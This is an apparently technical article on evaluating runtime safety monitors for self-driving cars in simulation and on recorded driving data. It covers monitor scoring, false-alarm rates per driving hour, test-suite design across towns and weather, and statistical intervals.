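*AutoAgent0* (2026), another paper from October, tests a complete safety layer on Fail2Drive. A separate detector lists the objects around the car, and a rule-based monitor scores each path that the driving model proposes:

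score = gates × (5 × time to collision + 5 × progress + 2 × lane keeping) / 12

The three terms in brackets range from 0 to 1. The gates set the score to zero if the monitor predicts a collision, a path off the road or a close approach to a pedestrian. A path passes if it scores at least 0.43. A path that comes too close to another car can still pass, with a score of 7/12 (0.58), if it makes full progress and keeps to its lane.

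If no path passes the monitor's check, the fallback prompts a vision-language model, Anthropic's Opus 5 in the main tests, to choose from a list of manoeuvres such as waiting, reversing or passing an obstacle on the left. The monitor checks the resulting path. If it rejects the path, it reports the reason and the model can choose again. If no manoeuvre passes the check, the car brakes.

The researchers added this layer to three driving models. The table shows the driving scores, and the gap is the score on familiar routes minus the score on altered ones.

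| Driving model | Familiar: alone / with layer | Altered: alone / with layer | Gap: alone / with layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD | 47.5 / 68.4 | 44.0 / 69.2 | 3.5 / −0.8 |
| SparseDriveV2 | 70.0 / 80.7 | 62.9 / 79.2 | 7.1 / 1.5 |
| BridgeDrive | 91.6 / 91.7 | 81.9 / 85.7 | 9.7 / 6.0 |

With every model, the layer improved performance more on the altered routes than on the familiar ones, so the gap narrowed without performance on the familiar routes getting worse. However, the gap narrowed by only 3.7 to 5.6 points, and the paper gives no confidence intervals for these changes. If the difference between the two gains varied from pair to pair with a standard deviation of 30 points, the standard error of the mean difference over 100 pairs would be 3 points.

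Even if the changes are real, they don't prove that the monitor generalises. As with ARGUS, the layer can help more where the driving model fails more often, and SparseDriveV2 failed on 26% of familiar routes and 47% of altered ones. Suppose the layer turns 69% of failures into successes and 9% of successes into failures on both kinds of route. The success rate would then rise by about 11 percentage points on familiar routes and 28 on altered ones, which is almost exactly what the researchers measured. The larger gain on altered routes could therefore occur even if the monitor were no better with unfamiliar events.

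The altered routes were new to the driving models but not necessarily to the layer. Its developers trained extra modules to detect pedestrians and static obstacles, using about 4,350 frames from CARLA. They don't say whether those frames showed any of Fail2Drive's animals or obstacles, and they didn't measure how much the modules contributed to the result. They also compared alarm thresholds on 34 of the benchmark's 200 routes. This probably mattered less, since a threshold of 0.43 succeeded on 30 of them and the next best on 29.

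A direct test would compare the monitor's miss and false-alarm rates on familiar and altered hazards, in hazard families that its developers had not used. The driving score can't replace these rates, because it also depends on the driving model and the fallback. For example, when the layer used only the rule-based monitor and braking, SparseDriveV2's collisions fell from 0.445 to 0.095 per route, but its success rate also fell, from 63.4% to 60.0%. The full layer, with better detection and the new manoeuvres, raised the success rate to 83.4%.

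The simulator also paused while the vision-language model chose a manoeuvre. The median wait was 4.2 seconds, during which a car at 50 km/h travels 58 metres. The scores therefore show what the layer could achieve if its fallback decided instantly.

The paper's second experiment, on the photorealistic benchmark NavSafe-∞, provides better evidence of transfer. The researchers left out the extra detection modules, and the layer still raised SparseDriveV2's success rate from 48.8% to 63.6% over 280 scenarios. It helped two weaker driving models even more. This suggests the approach doesn't depend entirely on CARLA or the added modules, although the test again measures the whole layer, not the monitor alone.

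*AutoAgent0* also includes a monitor that the researchers did calibrate and test on separate routes. It raises an alarm when SparseDriveV2 is uncertain which candidate path is best, and then slows or stops the car. The researchers set its threshold on 40 Fail2Drive routes and tested it on the other 160, with one run per route. With the monitor, the success rate fell from 75.0% to 60.0% on familiar routes and from 52.5% to 32.5% on altered ones. They built this monitor as a comparison for their own layer, so a more carefully designed version might do better. Using separate routes made the test fairer, but it could not make uncertainty a good sign of danger or stopping a good response to it.

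## False alarms per hour of ordinary driving

Even a monitor that is rarely wrong can raise frequent false alarms, because a car spends almost all its time in situations where nothing is about to go wrong. Most of the tests described so far are little help in measuring how often this happens in ordinary driving, because their routes contain staged hazards. Bench2Drive's 220 routes, for instance, total 33 km, or little more than an hour of driving at 30 km/h, with a hazard about every 150 metres.

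### Why hazard routes give the wrong rate

On the dry grid, where one moment in 20 was a hazard, 45 of the invented braking monitor's 64 alarms were correct. It raised false alarms in 2% of safe moments. If only one second in 10,000 of ordinary driving is hazardous, the same monitor would raise about one correct alarm and 200 false ones in 10,000 seconds, or just under three hours.

The 2% may not carry over to ordinary driving either. On a hazard route, many of the safe moments come just before or after the hazard, and these look quite different from an hour behind a lorry on a motorway. Driving the same kind of route for longer doesn't solve this. *EvoEye* (2026) tests a monitor on the driving system Apollo with 12 hours of simulated driving for each hazard scenario, such as cars cutting in on a highway, but those hours still don't represent ordinary driving.

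### How RiskMonitor predicts a collision

Recordings from real roads come closer to ordinary driving. Xiong, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Collision Risk Estimation via Loss Prediction in End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, introduced RiskMonitor, which estimates whether a planned path will bring the car too close to another road user within three seconds. They attached it to four driving models, UniAD, VAD, GenAD and SparseDrive, without retraining them.

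While such a model is learning, it receives a penalty, called a loss, for each kind of error. The collision loss is above zero if the planned path comes within 1 metre of a road user. Researchers can calculate this loss only once they know where everyone went, so RiskMonitor learns to predict at the moment of planning whether it will be above zero. Its inputs are the driving model's internal signals, with one list of numbers for the planned path and one for each road user. The stronger of its two versions also uses the distances between the planned path and the paths that the driving model predicts for the others. It scores each road user separately and adds the highest score to an overall score, because coming too close to one road user is enough to raise the loss above zero.

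The test data came from nuScenes, a public collection of recordings from Boston and Singapore. Caesar, Bankiti and colleagues (*nuScenes*, 2019) picked its 1,000 scenes of 20 seconds each from 15 hours of driving. Xiong and colleagues trained RiskMonitor on 700 scenes and tested it on 150 others, 50 minutes in total. These recordings are closer to ordinary driving than a staged route, but Caesar and colleagues deliberately chose interesting scenes, with dense traffic, construction sites or jaywalkers.

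Xiong and colleagues also tested RiskMonitor with UniAD in NeuroNCAP, a simulator that turns nuScenes scenes into near-crashes. The collision loss was positive in 50.4% of frames there, compared with 8.1% in the nuScenes recordings. At the threshold that caught half of the positive frames, 95% of alarmed frames were correct in NeuroNCAP but only 63% in nuScenes. Both figures imply a false alarm on about 2.6% of safe frames, so the monitor performed equally well in both tests, and the gap came from the different share of positive frames. If one frame in 1,000 were positive, about 2% of the monitor's alarms would be correct at the same error rates.

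### From frames to events

Counting frames also overstates how often a monitor interrupts the car. The nuScenes data has two labelled frames per second, so a cyclist who is never in danger could cause six false alarms in three seconds, which a passenger would experience as one. Xiong and colleagues therefore counted each unbroken run of alarmed frames as one event. They called an event false if no positive frame occurred during it or in the three seconds after it. They also grouped consecutive positive frames into collision episodes, and counted an episode as detected if an alarm came from three seconds before it started until it ended.

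The table shows the share of episodes detected by the stronger version of RiskMonitor at three rates of false-alarm events. The last three columns give results for a simple rule that raises an alarm if the planned path comes within 1 metre of the driving model's own predictions for other road users.

| Driving model | RiskMonitor: one per 120 s | One per 60 s | One per 30 s | Rule: one per 120 s | One per 60 s | One per 30 s |
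|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD | 53% | 69% | 84% | 39% | 68% | 75% |
| VAD | 34% | 46% | 71% | 31% | 46% | 48% |
| GenAD | 48% | 69% | 77% | 43% | 60% | 67% |
| SparseDrive | 54% | 58% | 73% | 44% | 66% | 70% |

RiskMonitor detected 33.6% to 54.0% of episodes at 30 false alarms an hour (one every two minutes) and 70.9% to 83.9% at 120 an hour (one every 30 seconds). At either rate, a car that braked at every false alarm would be very unpleasant to ride in. RiskMonitor was significantly better than the rule in four of the 12 comparisons and never significantly worse.

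The miss rate also depends on how well the driving model detects other road users. In 11% to 21% of the collision frames, the model had not detected the road user involved. With UniAD as the driving model and a false-alarm rate of 10% of safe frames, RiskMonitor caught 18% of these frames, compared with 79% of the collision frames in which UniAD had detected the road user. The researchers also had to exclude 23% of UniAD's frames because UniAD was tracking no vehicles in them. Many of these probably came from quiet roads, which are a large part of ordinary driving.

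Counting events has a weakness too, because it ignores how long each alarm lasts. A monitor that raised an alarm on every frame would have only one event per 20-second scene, or at most three a minute. Xiong and colleagues avoided this problem by lowering the threshold only until the event rate first reached its target. For other monitors, a team should report the share of time spent in alarm as well as the number of events.

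The same alarm can have different false-alarm rates depending on the unit used. *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (2026) reports that one alarm has a false-alarm rate of 5.3% per short interval and 10.0% per longer window. It warns that neither is a rate per driving hour.

### How many hours a claim needs

Xiong and colleagues state that 50 minutes of driving can't be used to measure a rate such as one false alarm per hour. If a monitor raises no false alarms, the 95% upper bound on its hourly rate is 3 divided by the hours driven, which is 3.6 per hour after 50 minutes. Lowering the bound to one per hour takes about three hours without a false alarm, and lowering it to one per 100 hours takes about 300. According to *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles*, researchers at the RAND Corporation used the same kind of calculation for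 fatal accidents. They found that self-driving cars would need to drive 275 million miles without a failure to show a rate of at most 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. False alarms are far more common than deaths, so their rate is much more practical to measure.

A test with some false alarms can still support the claim, but it has to be longer:

| False alarms observed | Hours for a bound of one per hour | Hours for a bound of one per 100 hours |
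|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 | 300 |
| 1 | 4.7 | 474 |
| 2 | 6.3 | 630 |
| 5 | 10.5 | 1,051 |

The team should choose the test length beforehand, since extending the test after every bad result makes it too easy to pass. Three hours is also risky, because a decent monitor that averages one false alarm every two hours has only a 22% chance of raising none in that time.

Driving 300 hours on the same commute gives a less reliable estimate of the false alarm rate than driving 300 hours on different roads. If the shadow of one bridge triggers a monitor, it will probably do so on every sunny trip.

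Some researchers already report results at a set number of false alarms per hour. *BATON* (2026) uses about 17 hours of real driving to test models that predict when control will pass between a human driver and the automation. At one false alarm per hour, the best models detected between 2% and 28% of these handovers, depending on the task. The result shows how much a model may miss at a false-alarm rate that drivers might tolerate, although handovers are not collisions.

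### Separate hours for each town and weather

Only the hours driven in rain provide evidence about false alarms in rain, which is a serious limit for nuScenes. Caesar and colleagues report that 19.4% of the labelled frames show rain and 11.6% were recorded at night. If the 150 test scenes have the same shares, they contain about ten minutes of rain and six minutes of night driving. Even with no false alarms, the upper bounds on the false alarm rate would be about 19 per hour in rain and 31 per hour at night.

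Xiong and colleagues don't report results separately by city, rain or night, so their paper doesn't show whether RiskMonitor interrupts a car more often in Singapore than in Boston. *RoCA* (2025) shows that such a comparison is possible by evaluating driving models separately on the Boston and Singapore parts of the same test set. Using fewer scenes can also exclude some conditions entirely. *The Decision Value of Perception Compute* (2026) describes a benchmark of 85 nuScenes scenes, 59 of them from one district of Singapore, with none at night or in rain, although the 850 scenes available for training and validation include 99 at night and 165 in rain.

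The nuPlan collection is much longer, with about 1,300 hours from four cities, according to *PC-Diffuser* (2026). *What Did I Learn?* (2025) puts its Boston and Singapore sets at around 120 hours each. If a monitor raised no false alarms in either set, the bound would be one per 40 hours in each city. A claim about rain in Boston would still depend only on the rainy hours recorded there.

In a simulator, the team can choose the conditions. Suppose it wants to show a rate of at most one false alarm per hour in four towns and three weather settings. Testing each of the 12 combinations separately takes at least 36 hours. If the team needs only one claim per town and one per weather setting, each hour can count towards both, so one hour in each combination is enough. This gives each town three hours and each weather setting four. But with only one hour of fog in the mountain town, the team could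 claim only that the rate for that combination is at most three per hour.

### Thirty minutes of normal driving in CARLA

In *LSRE*, Cheng, Zhou and colleagues (2025) tested a monitor in CARLA on 30 minutes of driving without staged hazards. The monitor checks social rules, such as making way for an ambulance or stopping for a school bus. During training, a vision-language model judged every tenth frame, and a small classifier learned to reproduce its judgments.

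The classifier's safety score fluctuates, so Cheng and colleagues added a time filter with two thresholds. The alarm starts when the score falls to the lower threshold and stops when it reaches the upper one. In between, the monitor keeps its previous state. With thresholds of −0.2 and 0.2, for example, a score that alternates between −0.1 and 0.1 from frame to frame never starts an alarm, whereas a single threshold at zero would switch the alarm on or off at every frame.

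The filter reduced false alarms from 8.29% to 0.98% of frames, or from about 150 seconds to 18 in half an hour of driving. Those 18 seconds could be one long alarm or, at ten frames a second, as many as 176 alarms of one frame each. The rate could therefore be anywhere from two to about 350 false alarms per hour. Cheng and colleagues don't count separate alarms or name the towns and weather settings.

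The paper also doesn't report how many warnings are missed or delayed because of the filter. The monitor caught 94% of unsafe frames in familiar scenarios, but the paper says that test did not rely on smoothing over time, so the 94% and the 0.98% may come from two different versions of the monitor.

The hazard clips would have been a poor substitute for normal driving for measuring false alarms. The accuracy and recall figures imply that the monitor raised false alarms on 6% to 33% of safe frames in these clips, depending on the scenario, compared with 8.29% in normal driving without the filter. Some of these may have been early warnings, since the monitor raised its alarm on average 2.5 seconds before the annotated start of a hazard, and a frame-by-frame count could treat those seconds as false alarms.

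### Why simple baselines matter

RiskMonitor uses a driving model's internal signals. In Advani's September 2026 audit, a monitor of that kind for VAD had an AUROC of 0.868, lower than the 0.924 of a simpler monitor that used only the car's motion data (including speed), the driving command and the planned path. Both predicted when VAD's planned path on nuScenes would be more than 2 metres from the human driver's path on average. Adding the internal signals to the simpler monitor gave an AUROC of 0.917, so they brought no measurable benefit.

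A weaker baseline would have led to the opposite conclusion. In a related test that also counted collisions as failures, internal signals scored 0.844, compared with 0.753 for the car's motion and the command, and 0.815 for the planned path and the command. Only the combination of motion, planned path and command scored higher than the internal signals, at 0.900.

The simple monitor had an advantage in these tests because the planned path is part of the definition of failure. When failure meant passing within 1 metre of a vehicle or pedestrian, whose positions the simple monitor did not receive, the two monitors scored about the same, 0.705 and 0.703. The stronger version of RiskMonitor reached 0.907 on VAD for a similar failure, but that test used different labels, and the monitor received the predicted paths of other road users. Neither study tested a trained monitor that had those paths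 but no internal signals, so it is unclear how much the signals contribute.

The driving command alone scored 0.795 at predicting heading errors of more than 10 degrees. These errors were rare on straight roads and common in turns, so a monitor could score well just by recognising a turn. On sharply curved paths, where most of the errors happened, every monitor performed close to chance.

This is a problem for any comparison between towns. Suppose a driving model makes errors in 30% of turning moments and 2% of others, and a monitor only gives turns a higher danger score. In a town where the car is turning 20% of the time, the monitor's AUROC is 0.82. On a motorway where the car is turning 2% of the time, the AUROC drops to 0.61, even though the monitor and the driving model's error rates are the same. A team that saw a similar drop in a complex monitor's AUROC might blame the unfamiliar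 scenery. Running this simple monitor in both places as a baseline would show the team that the mix of turns and straight roads could explain the drop.

A monitor that uses only speed, command and path may also transfer better, because its inputs don't include images of buildings or trees. Xiong and colleagues found that UniAD's internal signals differed strongly between recordings. But Advani gives no results by city or weather, so this advantage remains a guess.

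### What recordings leave out

The collision episodes in nuScenes occurred only in the driving models' plans, which entered a new one roughly every half minute, while human drivers drove the recorded cars safely. On the road, a driving model would replan moments later and might correct many of these plans. A small error could also put the car in a position that the human driver never reached, which a recording can't show.

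False alarms have no consequences in a recording. If the monitor controlled the brakes, needless braking could surprise the driver behind or cause another alarm when the car set off again. The number of false alarms in a recording may therefore be higher or lower than it would be with the monitor in control.

In a closed-loop test in NeuroNCAP that included braking, RiskMonitor reduced UniAD's collision rate from 63.9% to 23.7%. But all the scenarios were safety-critical, so the results barely reflected the downsides of needless braking. The thresholds produced false alarms on 6% to 20% of safe frames in the data used to set them. At 6%, the alarm would be on for more than three minutes in every hour of safe driving. The brake in this test also stayed on after the first alarm, so on an ordinary trip a false alarm would soon have stopped the car permanently.

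## What a broader test suite needs to include

To claim that its monitor works across towns, routes and weather, a team first has to specify which towns, routes and weather it means. These choices determine which conditions to test and how widely a good result applies.

### Describing the operating domain

ISO 34503, an international standard for describing operating domains, sorts their features into scenery, environmental conditions and dynamic elements. For the braking monitor from the dry grid, the scenery might be roads with up to three lanes per direction and gradients of up to 10%. The environmental conditions might include night, rain up to a stated intensity and fog with at least 100 metres of visibility. The dynamic elements are the other road users and the car itself, with a top speed of 50 km/h. Only tests within these limits support the claim, and they must cover every part of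 the domain to support it fully.

UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that a UN forum approved the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving systems in June 2026. The rules require manufacturers to demonstrate safety through simulation, track tests and real-world trials, according to WAM's *New global rules clear road for driverless vehicles* (2026). Virtual test tools must meet credibility criteria, and manufacturers must keep monitoring the cars' performance after release. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) adds that manufacturers must document a safety case, a structured argument that the system can drive safely.

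WAM reported that the first global rules for self-driving cars would enter into force in about a month, but The Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* reported that a UN official expected January 2027. The rules apply to the whole driving system, so a simulator test of a monitor can only be one part of the evidence. A research team still has to choose its own towns, routes and weather settings.

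### Factors and levels

A suite for CARLA could vary these factors:

| Factor | Levels |
|---|---|
| Town | 8 test towns, chosen for different road features |
| Route | 12 per town, drawn at random |
| Light and weather | Dry, rain and fog, each by day and at night |
| Traffic | Light or dense |
| Event on the route | Pedestrian steps out, vehicle crosses, lane is blocked, or no hazard |
| Driving model | 2, with different sensors |
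| Sensors | Working, dirty camera, or missing LiDAR returns |
| Random seed | 2 |
| Safety layer | On, off, or replaced by a simple baseline |

With one event per route, testing every combination would take 41,472 runs. Most teams will have to leave some combinations out, and they should choose which ones based on what they want to claim.

The towns should differ in their roads as well as their scenery, as Town04, Town05 and Town07 do. Within each town, a program should randomly choose each route's start and end points after the team has finished the design. The team can reject routes only under rules it set beforehand, such as a minimum length. Otherwise, the team might replace awkward routes with ones that suit the monitor.

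The six light and weather settings leave out low sun and wet roads under a clear sky, so the team should add a few routes for each of these two conditions.

The team also needs to know whether each staged hazard works as planned. Bulat, Ardelean and Kirby prepared 23 roadside objects for CARLA scenes in *Beyond Infraction Scores* (2026). Seven passed every check of the planned scene but tipped over, rolled, sank or fell through the road once the simulation started. In another scenario, a vending machine stood partly in the lane but always left a gap of at least 2.32 metres, yet their rule-based expert planner hit it in all 36 runs. A team that relied on this planner to judge whether the road was passable would have labelled every version as blocked, and counted correct alarms as false and false ones as correct.

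Fixing the random seed does not make CARLA repeat a run exactly. Bulat and colleagues ran the same scene with the same seed five times and got two different outcomes, with driving scores of 53.7 and 32.2. The runs were identical until a collision, after which the simulated physics diverged. Two seeds are therefore best treated as two samples from the same route.

### Separate towns for design, calibration and the final test

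Bench2Drive's routes cover 12 CARLA towns, enough to use two for design, two for calibration and eight for the final test. If the team wants to claim that the monitor works in unfamiliar surroundings, it should put similar towns, such as Towns 12 and 13, in the same group. The driving model and any network inside the monitor should also not have been trained on data from the test towns. This rules out models trained on all of Bench2Drive's data, unless the team limits its claim to familiar towns.

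Confidence thresholds need attention because they may not suit a new town. In *WZPlanner*, Sahu, Qian and colleagues (2026) trained a driving model called BF++ in Towns 1 and 10 and tested its perception on images from Towns 2 to 5. They used the F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, to measure how well it found the edges of roadworks. In Town 2, lowering the confidence threshold from 0.30 to 0.03 raised the score from 0.08 to 0.36. The network had drawn the same edges in both cases, so much of the failure came from the threshold. However, if a team chose 0.03 after seeing Town 2's results, Town 2 would no longer be a fair test of that threshold.

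The team should fix the threshold on the calibration towns and then report the false-alarm rate it produces in the test towns. That rate can differ from the target even without a change of town. *EvoEye* set its thresholds on 25 highway scenarios, only six of which contained a collision, and applied them unchanged to 75 others of the same type. The published precision and recall imply that the thresholds set for false alarms on 5% and 1% of safe frames produced about 7% and 1.9% in the test.

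A broader test suite also needs rules, set in advance, for when to repeat a run. Sahu and colleagues counted every run that ended because the car crashed, got stuck or left the route, and repeated a run only when the simulator or test software failed. Without such a rule, a team could remove bad results by blaming them on the simulator.

### Running each route with the layer on, off and replaced

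Running the same routes with and without the safety layer shows how much the layer changes. Sahu and colleagues compared their driving model, BF++, with SimLingo on 228 routes. BF++ had 47 collisions and SimLingo had 71. But a separate LiDAR rule controlled BF++'s speed, slowing the car as it approached an obstacle and stopping it if the obstacle was less than 2.4 metres away. SimLingo used its own speed control. Sahu and colleagues acknowledge that their comparison can't separate the effect of the driving model from that of the controller. Running BF++ with the rule switched off would have helped separate the two.

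In runs without the layer, the monitor should still record its alarms but not trigger the fallback. The team can then check each alarm against what happened without the fallback.

A test suite needs to compare a complex monitor with a simple one, as well as with no monitor, to show whether the added complexity is worthwhile. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (Tsai and Hariri, 2026) compared six versions of a car in a basic traffic simulator, using the same traffic and the same faulty commands for each, such as an instruction to skip a required checkpoint. Without a monitor, the car completed 44% of its missions. A simple monitor that checked only the current state triggered the fallback about 30 times per run, and the success rate was still 44%. The paper's own monitor, which predicted the consequences of each command, triggered the fallback about five times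 per run and raised the success rate to 73%.

The size of the improvement is less certain. Each version was tested in 108 runs, but on only three road layouts. The reported margins of error, eight or nine percentage points, were calculated as if the runs were independent. Every run in the comparison also contained faults, so the results don't show how often the monitor would interrupt a car receiving sensible commands.

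### From 2,304 runs to 768

Suppose the team has one driving model and working sensors. Eight towns with 12 routes each give 96 routes. Running each route in six weather settings, with the safety layer on and off and with two seeds, takes

96 × 6 × 2 × 2 = 2,304 runs

If each route gets only two of the six settings, the total falls to 96 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 768. The team could assign them at random, but then one town might get most of its fog on routes without hazards. This schedule for one town avoids that:

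| Event | First route | Second route | Third route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian steps out | Dry day, foggy night | Rainy day, rainy night | Foggy day, dry night |
| Vehicle crosses | Rainy day, foggy night | Dry day, foggy day | Dry night, rainy night |
| Lane is blocked | Foggy day, foggy night | Rainy day, dry night | Dry day, rainy night |
| No hazard | Dry night, foggy night | Foggy day, rainy night | Dry day, rainy day |

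Each row contains every weather setting exactly once, so in every town the monitor is tested on each event in each kind of weather, although on only one route. The schedule uses 12 of the 15 possible pairs of settings. The team should change which three it omits from town to town, so that every pair appears about equally often. It can include traffic density without adding runs by using light traffic with the first seed and dense traffic with the second.

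The smaller plan loses little precision for the overall average because it keeps all 96 routes. If the standard deviations are 6 points between towns and 20 between routes, as earlier, and the layer's effects in any two repeats of the same route have a correlation of 0.5, the standard error is 2.6 points for the full plan and 2.7 for the smaller one. Both figures come from the variance formula for single-town tests, with repeated runs converted to their effective number.

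Comparisons between weather settings lose much more precision. The full plan runs all 96 routes in each setting, so differences between routes cancel when the team compares two settings. The smaller plan runs 32 routes in each setting, and any two settings share only six or seven. Under the same assumptions, the standard error of the difference between two settings rises from about 1.4 to 4.0 points. The smaller plan could detect that the layer is 15 points less helpful in fog, but it would probably miss a difference of 4 points.

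The smaller plan also provides fewer hazards in each setting. Of the 96 routes, 72 include a hazard. If the monitor catches all 72 hazards and the routes are independent, the upper bound on its miss rate is 4%. Only 24 of these hazards occur on foggy nights, which gives a bound of 12% for that setting. The full plan includes all 72 in every setting, so the bound for foggy nights would also be 4%. Both plans have only nine hazards per town, so the bound for a single town is 28% even if the monitor catches all nine.

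These bounds also assume that each staged event becomes a real hazard. If the driving model stops for half the pedestrians without help, the monitor has fewer chances to miss one.

Adding a simple baseline as a third version of the layer raises the total from 768 to 1,152 runs, and adding a second driving model would double that. A smaller, separate set of runs could cover sensor faults, for example with one route per event in each town.

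Neither plan includes enough hazard-free driving to measure false alarms. If each route takes two minutes, the smaller plan has about three hours of it with the layer on, or half an hour in each weather setting. The earlier calculation of hours per false alarm showed that the team needs a separate block of hazard-free driving.

### Pairwise coverage is not a failure rate

Software testers often reduce the number of tests by using pairwise coverage, where every level of each factor occurs at least once with every level of each other factor. *From Particles to Perils* (Liang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) lists pairwise testing among the established methods for testing driving systems.

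Eight towns, six weather settings, four events and three sensor states make 576 combinations. A pairwise suite tests every pair of these settings in at least one run. It needs only 48 runs, one for each pairing of town and weather, because each run also tests five other pairs. For example, a run in Town07 on a rainy night with a pedestrian and a dirty camera covers six pairs.

This is an efficient way to find programming errors, such as a monitor that crashes whenever LiDAR returns are missing in fog. But 48 runs can cover at most a quarter of the 192 combinations of town, weather and event. The suite may therefore miss a failure that occurs only with pedestrians on rainy nights in hilly towns.

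Even a combination in the suite may look safe by luck. If the monitor misses 20% of pedestrians on rainy nights, a single run with one pedestrian will reveal the problem only one time in five. Pairwise coverage shows that the team tried each pair of conditions, but estimating a miss rate takes many independent hazards in those conditions.

The share of failures in such a suite isn't a rate for the operating domain either, because the suite gives fog as much weight as dry weather. To estimate an overall rate, the team has to weight each condition by how common it is:

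overall rate = sum of (share of driving in a condition × rate in that condition)

Suppose a monitor misses 5% of hazards in dry weather and 35% in fog. A suite with equal numbers of dry and foggy hazards gives a miss rate of 20%. If only 2% of the hazards in the operating domain occur in fog, the overall rate is 5.6%. Both the overall rate and the 35% rate for fog belong in the report, since the higher rate applies to a passenger in fog.

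### Reporting the worst condition and the right interval

Averages can hide large differences between conditions. In the roadworks study, SimLingo's average driving scores over all six towns were 60.6 in clear weather, 60.6 in fog and 60.3 in storms. In Town 10 alone, they were 54.4, 61.2 and 74.7, respectively. Part of that difference may be chance, because each setting had only 16 routes.

The team should publish the results for every town, weather setting and event, with the number of routes behind each, and point out the worst. The worst result is partly due to chance. Even if the layer worked equally well in all six weather settings of the 768-run plan, the lowest of the six averages would be about 4 points below the true value. Before blaming a weather setting, the team should test that setting again on new routes.

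To calculate an interval for new towns, the team can use a bootstrap, which repeatedly draws new samples from the results:

1. Draw eight towns at random from the eight tested, allowing the same town to appear more than once.
2. Within each drawn town, draw 12 routes in the same way.
3. Keep all runs of a route together, including both weather settings, both seeds, and the runs with the layer on and off.
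4. Calculate the average effect of the layer, and repeat the whole procedure 10,000 times.

The interval is the middle 95% of these averages. Drawing individual runs instead would treat two seeds on the same route as separate evidence and usually make the interval too narrow. With only eight towns, even the better method tends to give an interval that is slightly too narrow. A t-interval calculated from the eight town averages is a useful check, and it extends 2.4 standard errors in each direction instead of the usual 2.0. The eight simulated towns are not a random sample of real towns, and no interval can correct for that.

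### What 228 work-zone routes could not settle

Sahu and colleagues used one of the larger sets of CARLA routes, with 228 in total. They designed 76 layouts with roadworks in six towns and ran each on a clear day, at foggy dusk and on a stormy night. They compared driving models rather than monitors, but a team testing a safety layer would also have difficulty detecting small effects.

On the 180 routes in Towns 1 to 5, BF++ with LiDAR scored 1.09 points higher than the camera version, but the difference was not statistically significant. The published test statistic, also 1.09, implies a standard error of about 1 point. With that much variation, a test would need about 1,200 independent routes to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of this size. In Town 10, LiDAR raised the score by 3.6 points, so the apparent benefit also depends on which towns the average includes.

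A larger difference was also uncertain. Across 64 layouts, BF++ with LiDAR scored an average of 5.04 points more than SimLingo, with a 95% interval from −2.86 to 12.98. The researchers calculated this interval by resampling whole layouts, keeping each layout's weather runs together. With the same spread between layouts, a test would need about 320 of them to reliably detect a 5-point difference. Adding weather settings to the same 64 layouts would help much less than adding layouts. The interval applies only to new layouts in the same towns, because the researchers did not resample towns.

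The choice of towns strongly affected the number of crashes. Towns 2 and 5 contained less than a third of the routes but accounted for 77% of the collisions in the researchers' failure analysis, so leaving out those two towns would have made the driving look much safer.

The ranking also depended on the measure. Over all 228 routes, BF++ with LiDAR had the higher driving score, but SimLingo completed more routes perfectly, 87 to 76. A team should therefore choose its main measure before the test. For a safety layer, that could be the number of collisions prevented per route, reported alongside the loss of progress.

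### Searching for the monitor's mistakes

Random routes are good for estimating how often a monitor fails, but they can take a long time to reveal an unusual weakness. A search instead uses the results so far to choose the next test.

*EvoEye* searches for scenarios in which its own monitor is wrong. The monitor gives each moment a danger score between 0 and 1, and the correct label is 1 if a collision follows within three seconds and 0 if not. The average gap between score and label is the monitor's error for that scenario. The search picks an earlier scenario and looks at the errors in similar ones. If these errors are large or vary a lot, it will probably change the chosen scenario slightly, for example by giving another car a different starting speed. Otherwise, it usually draws a new one. After every 20 scenarios, *EvoEye* retrains the monitor on all the data.

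The researchers tested the monitor on scenarios that the search had not used. At the threshold set for 5% false alarms, six hours of searching raised the share of dangerous frames caught from 49% to 56% on a highway and from 65% to 75% at an intersection. With six hours of random scenarios instead, the monitor caught 43% and 70%. Part of the advantage on the highway came from a slightly higher false-alarm rate. Both scenario types also appeared in training, so the test shows that searching can fill gaps within known kinds of hazard, but not that the monitor works on new kinds.

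Crashes are far more common in these scenarios than on real roads. Even before the search began, 34% of the highway training scenarios and 77% of the intersection ones ended in a collision. The researchers had drawn them at random, but from scenario types chosen for being dangerous. A search can raise the share further just by spending more time where it has already found failures.

### Finding the point where a layer stops working

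A different approach changes one measured factor in steps. Bulat and colleagues parked two cars at the sides of a road and narrowed the gap between them from 3.64 metres to zero in 12 steps. For each driving model, they plotted one curve for the share of runs in which it tried to drive through and another for the share in which it passed without contact. The point where a curve crosses 50% is a failure boundary.

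For the driving model TFv6, both boundaries were close to 2.8 metres, so it usually stopped when it could not get through. BridgeDrive and SimLingo tried to drive through every gap, even when the cars blocked the road completely. On the four narrowest gaps, which the researchers classified as blocked, SimLingo hit the cars in all 12 runs and still averaged a driving score of 52.2. The three systems that stopped every time scored 38 to 41, because stopping reduced the share of the route they completed.

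As an alternative, the researchers averaged how often a system passed cleanly on passable roads and how often it stopped on blocked ones. A system that always stops or always drives on can score at most 50%. A test of a safety layer needs the same balance between cases where it should intervene and cases where it should not.

A team could use this method to compare how a safety layer performs in two kinds of weather. It could have a pedestrian step out at distances from 5 to 50 metres and find the distance at which the layer prevents half of the collisions. That distance should be clearly longer on the wet descent, where the car needs twice the braking distance, than on the dry grid. If it is the same in both places, the simulator's wet road may not be slippery.

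The overall failure rate in such a series has no meaning outside it, because adding ten more gaps that are too narrow would raise the rate without any change in the driving model.

### Estimating a rare failure rate in varied weather

A search can also estimate a failure rate if it keeps track of how likely each scenario was. Norden, O'Kelly and Sinha (2019) did this for OpenPilot, a driver-assistance system, in *Efficient Black-box Assessment of Autonomous Vehicle Safety*. They simulated about 1 km of highway in Town04 with five other vehicles. Each simulation lasted up to ten seconds and had its own sun height, cloud, rain, road wetness, starting positions and driving behaviour. They defined a failure as the cars being less than 0.1 seconds from a collision at their current speeds.

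The method breaks a rare event into a series of more common ones. Suppose the team runs 1,000 random simulations and keeps the most dangerous tenth. It copies these, changes them slightly in a way that preserves the original probabilities, and runs them again. If the simulations reach the failure threshold after four rounds, each keeping a tenth, the estimated probability of failure is 0.1⁴, or one in 10,000.

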